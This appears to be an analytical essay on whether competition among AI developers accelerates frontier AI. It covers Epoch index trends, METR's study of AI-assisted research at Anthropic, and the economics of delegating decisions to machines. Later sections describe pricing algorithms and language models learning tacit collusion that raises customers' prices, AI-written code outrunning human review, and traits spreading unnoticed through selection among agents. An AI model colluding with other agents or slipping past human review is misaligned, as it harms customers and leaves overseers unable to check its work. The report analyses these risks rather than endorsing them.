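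Aghion and his co-authors found that innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an upside-down U. They used British data from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how thin profit margins were. As *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (2024) explains, the escape-competition effect tends to dominate where firms are neck and neck, and Schumpeter's effect where a leader faces followers.

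Later evidence is mixed. According to the same paper, Polder and Veldhuizen found a similar curve in Dutch industry in 2012, but they also found that the spread of technology between firms can make the effect of competition on innovation negative. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers instead of an inverted U. These cross-industry comparisons are also hard to interpret, because a successful invention can raise a firm's profit margin and so make its industry look less competitive. Even if the curve is right, it does not show where a handful of AI developers would be on it.

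An inverted U can also appear in theory for a different reason. *Competing Bandits* (2020) models two firms that choose between learning algorithms. A better algorithm sometimes has to try options that currently look worse to find out whether they are better. If every user goes to whichever firm currently looks even slightly better, neither firm adopts the better algorithm. If users choose at random, the firms have no reason to improve. Innovation is strongest in between, when users respond to quality but some tolerate experimentation.

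### Imitation and the reward for being first

Arrow thought that free markets would underinvest in research even without a monopoly, partly because inventors cannot stop others from using their discoveries. Patents help, but people can often learn from a patented invention and make a related one without paying the inventor. He expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research. Secrecy protects the inventor's reward but makes research less efficient, because research builds on earlier results.

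In the patent race, the effect of rivalry on the speed of discovery depends on how well the winner is protected from copying. Suppose the losing firm can copy the discovery at once, so that each firm gets $4 billion whoever succeeds. Each rival then chooses a discovery rate of 0.87, for a total of 1.74. This is slower than one firm with one laboratory, because each rival hopes the other will pay for the discovery.

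Between these extremes, rivals are faster than a common owner as long as the loser gets less than about $2.44 billion, or 30%, of the $8 billion prize. This threshold is the value of each laboratory's place in the race under the common owner. If the loser gets less, each firm harms the other by winning, so both race harder than is best for them jointly. If the loser gets more, each firm benefits the other by winning, so both do too little. Rivalry can therefore speed up development even when the winner does not take the whole prize, but only if the split is fairly unequal.

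Competition can also make a more capable product less profitable, even without imitation. In *Power Couple?*, a study of AI and renewable energy, Gui and Dai (2026) include one version of their model in which two AI developers first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Sharing the market reduces each developer's potential reward, and competition can also make revenue grow more slowly as capability rises. Both effects make the developers more sensitive to the cost of electricity and less willing to build the most capable system possible.

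In a large enough market, this restraint doesn't stop developers from choosing the maximum capability. With Gui and Dai's estimates for the United States, both developers do so once the market's potential value exceeds $170.5 billion. Gui and Dai consider a market that large plausible because American AI investment reached $285.88 billion in 2025. The comparison is loose, since investors may spend more than customers will ever pay. The result also comes from numerical experiments, and the estimate of how fast customers' willingness to pay rises with capability is based on only three annual observations per region.

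The model also has no reward for finishing first, so it describes competition without a race. Fudenberg and Koh, who do model a contest over time, find that two rivals advance the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. They assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain in profit a firm gets from its own progress. If it did, their result might not hold.

### When rivalry would speed up AI

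These theories suggest that rivalry speeds up innovation if the winner keeps much more of the reward than the loser, followers have a real chance of overtaking the leader, and extra effort can produce results sooner. Even after competition reduces the reward, it must still be large enough to cover the cost of the research.

AI seems to meet the condition about followers. Amodei said at Davos that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace, and a new method can let a trailing developer move ahead. Secrecy may also help followers stay in the race. In the 1983 model, they do so partly because leaders can't see exactly what they are doing.

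The size of the reward is probably not an obstacle to AI research, at least while investors expect it to be enormous. Schumpeter worried that competitive firms would lack the profits to pay for research, but an AI developer can raise money against expected profits.

It is less clear how unequal the reward is. If the first developer to build AGI gained a permanent lead, as Aschenbrenner expects, that developer would get nearly all of the reward. After an ordinary model release, however, competitors can study the product and offer something similar. If they can do so within months, they may take enough of the reward to remove much of the incentive to be first, though a few months of higher sales could still be worth a lot.

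The condition about effort is the most doubtful. In the patent race, a firm can always go faster by paying more. If the supply of chips held the two rivals' combined discovery rate at 3.12, they would go no faster than the common owner, and their rivalry would mostly push up the price of chips. Over several years, high prices should lead manufacturers to build more factories, so rivalry might still speed up AI, but with a delay. Rivalry could also speed up AI research that depends less on chips, such as finding better algorithms.

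## How rivalry has affected the pace of frontier AI

Nobody can directly measure how much rivalry speeds up AI. That would require comparing how fast the frontier moved in two versions of the industry with the same chips, money and ideas, one with close rivals and one without. There is only one AI industry, and it gained strong competitors during the same years in which it gained more chips, investment and better methods.

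Even that test would miss part of rivalry's effect. It would hold money constant and show whether rivals get more out of a given budget, but a company may have a large budget only because it fears a competitor. If AI improved because companies bought more chips, rivalry could still be the reason they bought them.

### How the Epoch index works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the most useful long-run measure of the frontier, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. A single benchmark is of little use over several years because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index explains that benchmarks can be compared using the results of models tested on both easier and harder ones.

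Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a model's expected score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score about 25% and one at 150 about 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

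Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A point has no meaning outside this scale, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which may not be twice as much useful progress.

Epoch calculates the index from test scores alone, without data on release dates, companies or computing power, so the index can show when the frontier sped up but not why. Google DeepMind, one of the competitors, funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers helped write it, though Epoch runs the index independently.

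### Changes of leader and the speed of progress

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the long lead shows how long rivals needed to match an unusually strong model, while the short ones suggest that competition has become much fiercer.

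Counting how many models have led exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, because a company sometimes replaces its own leading model. By Epoch's dates, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini as the leading model in December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 61 days later. OpenAI led for at least 194 consecutive days from September 2024, although neither of its leading models in that period led for 100 days.

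Some of the gaps are also too small to trust. In the June data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.00, and the margin of error for each spans more than ten points.

The growth of the best score bears more directly on whether rivalry speeds up AI. The score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward, according to Epoch AI, which warns that its pre-2023 figures are very uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Growth on that measure also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024, according to Epoch AI.

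The timing of the acceleration is weak evidence that rivalry caused it. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead about a month earlier, but a frontier model takes many months to plan and train, so developers could hardly have responded that quickly. They might have been responding to ChatGPT, which came out 16 months before the acceleration. With only one acceleration to explain, almost anything that happened in the previous two years could have caused it.

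Followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). Their organization had estimated a three-month lag the previous October. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. These short lags are evidence of close competition but not of faster progress, because quick imitation can also reduce the reward for leading.

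### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined group launched its first Gemini model in December.

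Bard's launch is good evidence that rivalry can change a release date. Google presented LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in May 2021 but gave the public only limited access to it. It then opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

The episode is weaker evidence that rivalry advances capability. Bard made existing technology available without advancing the frontier. The merger may well have advanced it by putting more researchers and chips behind one model. But nobody knows whether Google would have merged the laboratories without ChatGPT, or when Gemini would have appeared.

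Google's capital spending did not jump immediately after ChatGPT's release. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent about $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023. Meta's capital spending fell over the same period, from about $32 billion to $28 billion. Data centers take time to plan and AI chips were scarce in 2023, so the companies may have reacted to ChatGPT before their spending showed it.

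### American developers after DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests and cost far less to use. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

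OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it invigorating to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini later that week, but that launch was on schedule, since Altman had said in December, a month before DeepSeek released R1, that o3-mini would come out around the end of January. Outsiders cannot tell which releases OpenAI moved without knowing its earlier plans.

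OpenAI also released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years, in August 2025. DeepSeek's success is a plausible reason for that decision. But the larger model scored more than 9 points below GPT-5, which came out two days later, so it did not advance the frontier.

The large technology companies announced enormous budgets around the time DeepSeek released R1. Microsoft announced before the release that it planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 financial year. Meta announced $60 billion to $65 billion four days after the release, and Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion in early February. Companies prepare such budgets over months, so R1 probably had little to do with most of these figures. But the companies did not cut their plans when a rival seemed to have made a good model cheaply.

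Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $52.5 billion in 2024 to about $91 billion in 2025, well above the February plan. Meta spent about $72 billion that year. Fear of rivals may explain some of this spending, but so may growing demand for AI services. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much, which is consistent with either explanation.

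### Other explanations for the pace

Close competition and fast progress can have the same cause. Suppose three developers all use improving chips and published methods, which add 15 points a year to the score of the best model any of them can build. They each launch one model a year, spaced four months apart, and ignore one another. The lead still changes hands three times a year, and the frontier rises by 15 points. If the chips and methods improved twice as fast, progress would double without any more rivalry.

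Ideas that spread between laboratories help both followers and the leader, as does cheaper computing. A follower can save money by using methods that others have already shown to work, and the same methods help the leader build its next model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model took about a seventh as much computing to train, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

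Epoch AI's main explanation for the acceleration in 2024 is new training methods. In a separate analysis, it found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures. The data best fit two trends, with reasoning models starting higher and improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models about five months after the estimated date of the acceleration in the index, so the dates match only loosely. Rivalry may have encouraged OpenAI to look for a new method, but the method would have sped up progress whatever OpenAI's reason for looking.

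Investors' optimism about AI can also produce rivals and progress together, because it lets several companies raise money for research at once. Investors' expectations may also affect launch dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. It may have timed the launch as much to attract investors as to compete with OpenAI or Google.

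The most detailed evidence about why progress sped up concerns the use of AI in AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

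If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, then by that estimate AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and everything else, including any increase in rivalry, accounts for 0.2. The split applies only to the acceleration, so rivalry could still explain part of the original pace. It could also be one reason Anthropic used AI so heavily in its research.

METR called the 80% estimate very uncertain. It said that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Faster individual work also does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

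Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also cited commercial sensitivity. If he is right that the details would help others go faster, secrecy between competitors is slowing some of them down.

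### Releases and research

Rivalry may change what companies release more than how fast their research goes. A developer whose research gains 15 points a year could launch a model that is 5 points better every four months, or one that is 1.25 points better every month. Monthly launches would win more attention and shorten rivals' time at the top, but they would not speed up the research and might slow it by taking engineers away from longer projects.

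Some launches offer only small gains. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes another index of AI models, described Google as releasing models faster with Gemini 4 Neon. The model was slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. The lower price benefits customers, but a release like this does little to advance the frontier.

Companies advertise their benchmark results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, it published a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If developers train their models to do well on particular tests, scores rise faster than usefulness, and an index built from those scores exaggerates progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps some of its test material private to make such training harder.

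Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against the idea that competition has diverted effort from research to releases. METR found three that had finished training between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. At least at Anthropic, research was moving faster than the released models suggested.

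### What a single developer might have done

The closest example of a frontier developer without close rivals is OpenAI in the year after it released GPT-4. For 352 days, no released model, including OpenAI's own, passed GPT-4 on the index. One would expect this if a leader with a comfortable advantage felt little need to release something better. But this is only one case. OpenAI may have needed a year to build a better model regardless of competition, and Google was already trying to catch up.

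A single well-funded developer could pool chips and researchers that are now split among companies, and it would not have to keep its methods from competitors. Monopolies have sometimes paid for fundamental research. Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T's telephone monopoly, invented the transistor in 1947.

A single developer would probably try fewer approaches than competing companies, and poor judgment by its management could delay the whole field. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021, but OpenAI showed how many people wanted to use one.

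This evidence doesn't support putting a percentage on rivalry's contribution to the pace of frontier AI. Rivalry clearly brought forward Google's public chatbot, and it probably influenced what OpenAI released after R1. The case that it sped up research is weaker, because new training methods and AI assistance explain much of the two measured accelerations. The biggest uncertainty is how much companies would have spent without the fear of falling behind, which can't be determined from their published budgets. Rivalry accounts for a large part of the computing behind recent models if they would have spent half as much, but very little if expected demand alone would have led them to spend nearly the same amount.

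## Why competitors hand decisions to machines

Delegation means letting a manager, a program or an AI system decide on one's behalf. Even a monopolist has reasons to delegate, such as saving on wages. Rivalry adds to the pressure only if competitors' actions make delegation more valuable. This can happen when rivals' machines act faster than people can, so that a firm that waits for a person's approval acts too late. Delegating to an aggressive agent can also work as a commitment that makes rivals retreat, even if the agent is no better at the job than its owner.

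### Speed and high-frequency trading

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose one firm's program is offering shares at £10.01 when a related price jumps, so that the shares are now worth £10.03. The firm wants to cancel its offer before anyone else accepts it. Stock exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest message wins even if everyone saw the price jump at the same moment. If six firms are equally fast and one of them made the offer, that firm loses five times out of six. Traders call accepting such outdated offers latency arbitrage, or sniping. A firm that left its cancellations to a person would lose almost every time, since people take about a fifth of a second to react.

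Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared a futures contract on the S&P 500 index with a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices should move together, but after one moves, the other is briefly out of date. The typical opportunity to profit from this lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had raised the speed a trader needed but hardly changed what the fastest trader earned from each opportunity. Across the market, traders earned about $75 million a year from this one trade.

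Measuring all such races was harder because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts, for 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). About 4% of the time, random delays inside the exchange gave the race to a message that had arrived second. NBER's summary of the research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), gives an average race length of 79 microseconds; a person takes about 2,500 times as long to react.

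The average race was worth about £2, but together the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of them. Firms that post offers recover their losses from sniping by charging everyone a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17%, which they consider significant for large investors but too small for ordinary households to worry about.

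High-frequency trading programs do some good by keeping offers available for others to accept. But probably no one would invest differently because a share price reflected some news five microseconds sooner. Trading firms have paid for microwave links between cities, specialized chips and space next to the exchanges' computers to gain those microseconds. Their spending is an especially clear example of how competition can drive machine capability with little public benefit.

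Budish and colleagues blame the races on the design of the exchanges. They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at one price. A trader with a 10-microsecond advantage would then benefit only from news that arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, or about one piece of news in 10,000. Traders who wanted the same underpriced shares would also have to outbid each other, which would push the price up to what the shares were worth. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that such auctions would probably make brief crashes less likely. The firms that profit from the races have good reason to oppose the change.

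These auctions would end most of the spending on speed, but they would not return any decisions to people, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to approve a trade.

Most markets do not reward speed this way. An insurer may win customers by settling claims faster, but not by settling them five microseconds faster. Armed forces may face stronger pressure, since a slow response to an attack can be fatal. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) predict "synthetic competition", in which firms run by AI agents compete at machine speed. Their evidence is a start-up whose three founders hope to reach $30 million in annual revenue without hiring anyone else, and an imagined future for the airline Ryanair. These examples illustrate the idea but don't show that ordinary firms are heading that way.

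### Aggressive agents as a commitment

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling noted that a negotiator can gain by handing a decision to someone with different motives, because the other side then knows that pleading is useless. John Vickers applied the idea to firms in 1985. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd analyzed owners who care only about profit but can reward their managers for sales as well as profit.

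Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit. When they sell Q units in total, the price is 20 − Q dollars. Each firm chooses its quantity without seeing the other's choice. An owner who expects the rival to sell r units earns the most by selling (10 − r)/2 units. If both owners do this, each sells 3.33 units at a price of $13.33 and earns $11.11.

Now suppose each owner hands the decision to an agent and bases 80% of the agent's reward on profit and 20% on sales revenue. The agent therefore counts only 80% of the firm's costs and acts as if each unit cost $8. Its best choice rises to (12 − r)/2. Both agents sell 4 units, the price falls to $12, and each firm earns only $8. The table gives each owner's profit in dollars, with firm A first.

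| | B's agent maximizes profit | B's agent also seeks sales |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent maximizes profit** | 11.1, 11.1 | 7.1, 12.4 |
| **A's agent also seeks sales** | 12.4, 7.1 | 8, 8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B kept selling 4 units, A's owner could earn $9 by cutting output to 3. But when A's owner withdraws the sales incentive, B's agent knows that A will sell less, so it sells more. A then sells 2.67 units and B sells 4.67. The price rises by only 67 cents, and A's profit falls from $8 to $7.1. A's owner therefore keeps an incentive that both owners would like to see abolished. Customers benefit from the incentives because they get more of the product at a lower price.

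Whether a firm loses from delegation can depend on when it moves. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) finds that if firms choose quantities one after another, delegation raises the profits of late movers and lowers those of early movers.

The commitment works only if rivals know how the agent will behave. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and suggest that in practice they would learn them through repeated dealings. A company that secretly gave its AI system aggressive instructions would not deter rivals at first. A program may follow orders more reliably than a manager, but its owner can quickly rewrite it, so the company would also have to convince rivals that it wouldn't change the instructions as soon as they refused to back down.

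An owner could avoid the trap by ordering its agent to sell 3.33 units whatever happened. A rival could not make such an agent sell less, so it would gain nothing by being aggressive, and each firm could keep earning $11.1. Fershtman and Judd think this is unrealistic when demand is uncertain, because owners want agents that can respond to events, even though this flexibility lets rivals manipulate the agents.

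The incentive to distort an agent's goals also weakens as the number of competitors grows. In this example, the weight on sales would fall from 20% with two firms to about 9% with ten. Commitment should therefore matter more among a few AI developers than among the thousands of firms that use their products.

### When firms compete on price

The result reverses if firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices instead of quantities. Suppose each firm sells 11 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own markup over cost, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's markup. Owners who set prices themselves each choose a markup of $3.67 and earn $26.89. If they can delegate, they give their agents incentives that raise the markup to $4, and each owner earns $28.

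When a firm commits to a higher price, its rival can raise its price too. Each owner therefore wants an agent that is reluctant to chase sales, and Fershtman and Judd find that owners will penalize sales to get one. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also concluded that delegation makes quantity competition fiercer and price competition more like collusion.

This contrast depends on what owners can put in the contract. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that if owners have enough control over their agents' incentives, the outcome is the same whether both agents compete on price, both on quantity, or one on each.

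Whether firms compete on quantity or price, their owners gain something by delegating, given what their rivals do. This supports the premise that rivalry leads owners to hand decisions to machines. But owners want aggressive agents only when they compete on quantity. AI developers compete in both ways. Building data centers years in advance resembles choosing a quantity, while setting subscription prices is closer to price competition.

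### Algorithms that keep prices high

Automation can also reduce competition without any owner planning it. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors found that simple learning algorithms could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Sara Fish and co-authors reported similar results for language models in 2024.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) tested an algorithm of this kind on people. In its market, 60 simulated customers buy from whichever of two firms is cheaper and will pay at most 4. If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 a round. A firm that undercuts to 3 earns 180 once. The algorithm punishes it by charging 1 in the next round, and returns to 4 after both have charged 1, a round in which each earns 30. Undercutting therefore earns 180 + 30 = 210 over two rounds,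 while staying at 4 earns 240. The algorithm learned this rule by playing against other algorithms.

The 300 participants used the algorithm differently than the simulations might suggest. One group set prices by hand, another could hand over pricing for a whole game, and a third could take the algorithm's advice but override it. More people adopted the algorithm when they could override it, though adoption fell in both groups as they gained experience. By the last game, both groups that had the algorithm set lower prices than the group without it, largely because people overrode or undercut the algorithm. The participants played for modest stakes in a laboratory, so firms might behave differently. But the experiment suggests that an algorithm that colludes with copies of itself may not collude in a market where people still set some of the prices.

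Normann and colleagues cite a large online retailer whose algorithms set prices unless someone intervenes, and hotels where algorithms only recommend prices to managers. They also cite studies in which pricing algorithms raised prices or markups in fuel retailing, online shopping and rental housing.

A firm may even prefer an algorithm that learns more slowly than its rival's. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. In one example, both firms earn 8 if they charge a high price and lose 1 if they charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Each firm does better with the low price whatever the other charges, and both algorithms eventually settle on it. Switching to the low price gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if its rival's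 price is low, so when one algorithm cuts its price sooner, the other has a stronger reason to follow. If the rival's algorithm learns at a speed of 1, a firm does best with a speed of about 0.91, because slower learning prolongs the profitable period before both prices fall.

When undercutting a high-price rival is worth more than matching a low-price one, the model instead predicts that each firm always wants a faster algorithm. Whether competition rewards speed therefore depends on how rivals' machines respond.

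This evidence weakens the idea that automation and rivalry must keep intensifying each other. It is weaker evidence against delegation itself, since a firm has good reason to go on using an algorithm that keeps its prices high. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) adds that the systems that let AI agents carry out complicated plans can also help them coordinate without an explicit agreement. That coordination would harm customers by raising prices.

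### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Firms bear many of the costs of their agents' mistakes, so they have a reason to keep people involved. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, and the firm needed a rescue within days. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares.

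Suppose a firm spends $5 in wages and delay to have someone check each decision, and the check catches a mistake in one decision out of 500. If a mistake costs $1,000, the check saves an average of $2 per decision, so the firm drops it. If a mistake costs $10,000, the check saves $20 and the firm keeps it. Rivalry can change this calculation by making delay more expensive. If waiting for approval loses enough customers to raise the cost of each check to $25, the firm will drop it even when mistakes cost $10,000.

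The firm will also check too little if someone else pays for the damage. Suppose a check costs $5 and saves $20 on average by making a $10,000 loss less likely. If outsiders bear $9,000 of that loss, the check saves the firm only $2, so the firm drops it. Liability should therefore slow delegation most where the firm can't pass the damage on to others.

### AI agents and human review

Software development offers some of the best evidence on what happens to human approval when AI does more of the work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests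 from January 2024 to April 2026.

At the company studied by He and colleagues, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of that increase may have had other causes. Their main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

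Human reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

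This resembles the pressure in high-frequency trading, though on a scale of days instead of microseconds. A person could still read any one change, but there were too many to read them all. Other firms could reach the same point by copying a successful rival's methods, even if none set out to remove human approval.

The company may, however, have removed review it didn't need. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss some defects and problems that appear only when someone has to maintain the code.

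The study is also weaker evidence about rivalry than about delegation, because the pressure came from a target that management set, and the research does not establish whether competitors prompted it. The company was unusually favorable to AI, too, and did not limit its developers' spending on AI tools. Managers elsewhere have pushed adoption more strongly. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues.

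## What competition among AI agents selects for

Competition can change AI systems in ways that nobody chooses. This happens in training, when a developer sets a system against copies of itself. It can also happen in markets, when people keep and copy the systems that earn the most and drop the others.

### Training against rivals

In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself or its earlier versions. Each improvement also makes the opponent stronger, so the program always has a rival near its own level. Gerald Tesauro used self-play for backgammon in the early 1990s. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, trained by self-play without any human games, beat all earlier versions of AlphaGo.

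OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment showed how competition can lead agents to develop a series of strategies and counter-strategies. Two teams moved around a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders scored a point whenever no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' score was the reverse. Neither team earned points for using the objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. Tens of millions of games later, the seekers learned to climb in using the ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. Much later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. The hiders responded by locking every box in place.

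Researchers were reporting useful results from self-play with language models by 2024, and several new methods followed in 2025. Bo Liu and colleagues trained a small model to play Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against itself. Its results on mathematics tests improved by 8.6%, although the training included no mathematics. In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. The reward for writing a problem is highest when the solver gets it right about half the time, and disappears once the solver has mastered it. Late in 2025, researchers at Meta had a model plant bugs in real programs and learn to repair them, which raised its score on a standard programming test by 10.4 points.

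Self-play works best when there is a reliable way to decide who won. Go has rules for this, and a repaired program can be checked by running its tests. R-Zero has no answer key and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the solver was learning from more wrong answers. An AI system that runs a firm would have to judge contracts and plan products, and no simple rule can score that work.

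A program can also keep beating its earlier versions without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that switches from rock to paper to scissors beats its previous strategy each time, but the next switch takes it back to rock. Self-play can leave weaknesses that the program never exploits in itself. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play. A strong amateur then used the same strategy to win without a computer's help.

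A monopolist could run all of these experiments in its own data centers. Self-play therefore supports the premise that rivalry speeds up capability only if competition makes developers use self-play sooner or more heavily.

### Lewontin's conditions

Selection changes how common different traits are, because systems or firms with some traits survive longer or leave more copies. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it. Individuals must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals (heredity), and some variants must leave more copies than others because of their differences (differential reproduction). These conditions do not require genes or living things.

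AI agents meet these conditions to some degree. Two businesses may give the same model different instructions and tools, so their agents behave differently. Anyone with access to an agent's files can copy them exactly. If an agent handles complaints cheaply, its owner may run thousands of copies and other firms may imitate it. Owners switch off agents that do badly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the conditions to families of models, which multiply through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies them to firms, whose routines store knowledge and change under selection much as genes do.

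The most advanced models inherit traits from their predecessors less reliably, because engineers redesign much of a model between releases. Engineers can therefore remove in one step a trait that selection might take many rounds to eliminate.

Even a small advantage can change a population quickly if the rounds are short. Suppose 1% of agents have a trait that makes their numbers grow 10% faster per round than other agents' numbers. At first there is one agent with the trait for every 99 without it, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. The two groups are equal after n rounds, where 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48. The trait would be easy to overlook for much of that time, since only about 10% of agents have it after 25 rounds, but about 90% have it after 71.

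The trait would spread to half of the agents in less than a year if firms replaced them every week, but it would take half a century if firms replaced them once a year. With a 1% advantage, spreading that far would take about 460 rounds of replacement. In a small population, a rare trait could also disappear by chance before it spread.

### The arithmetic market

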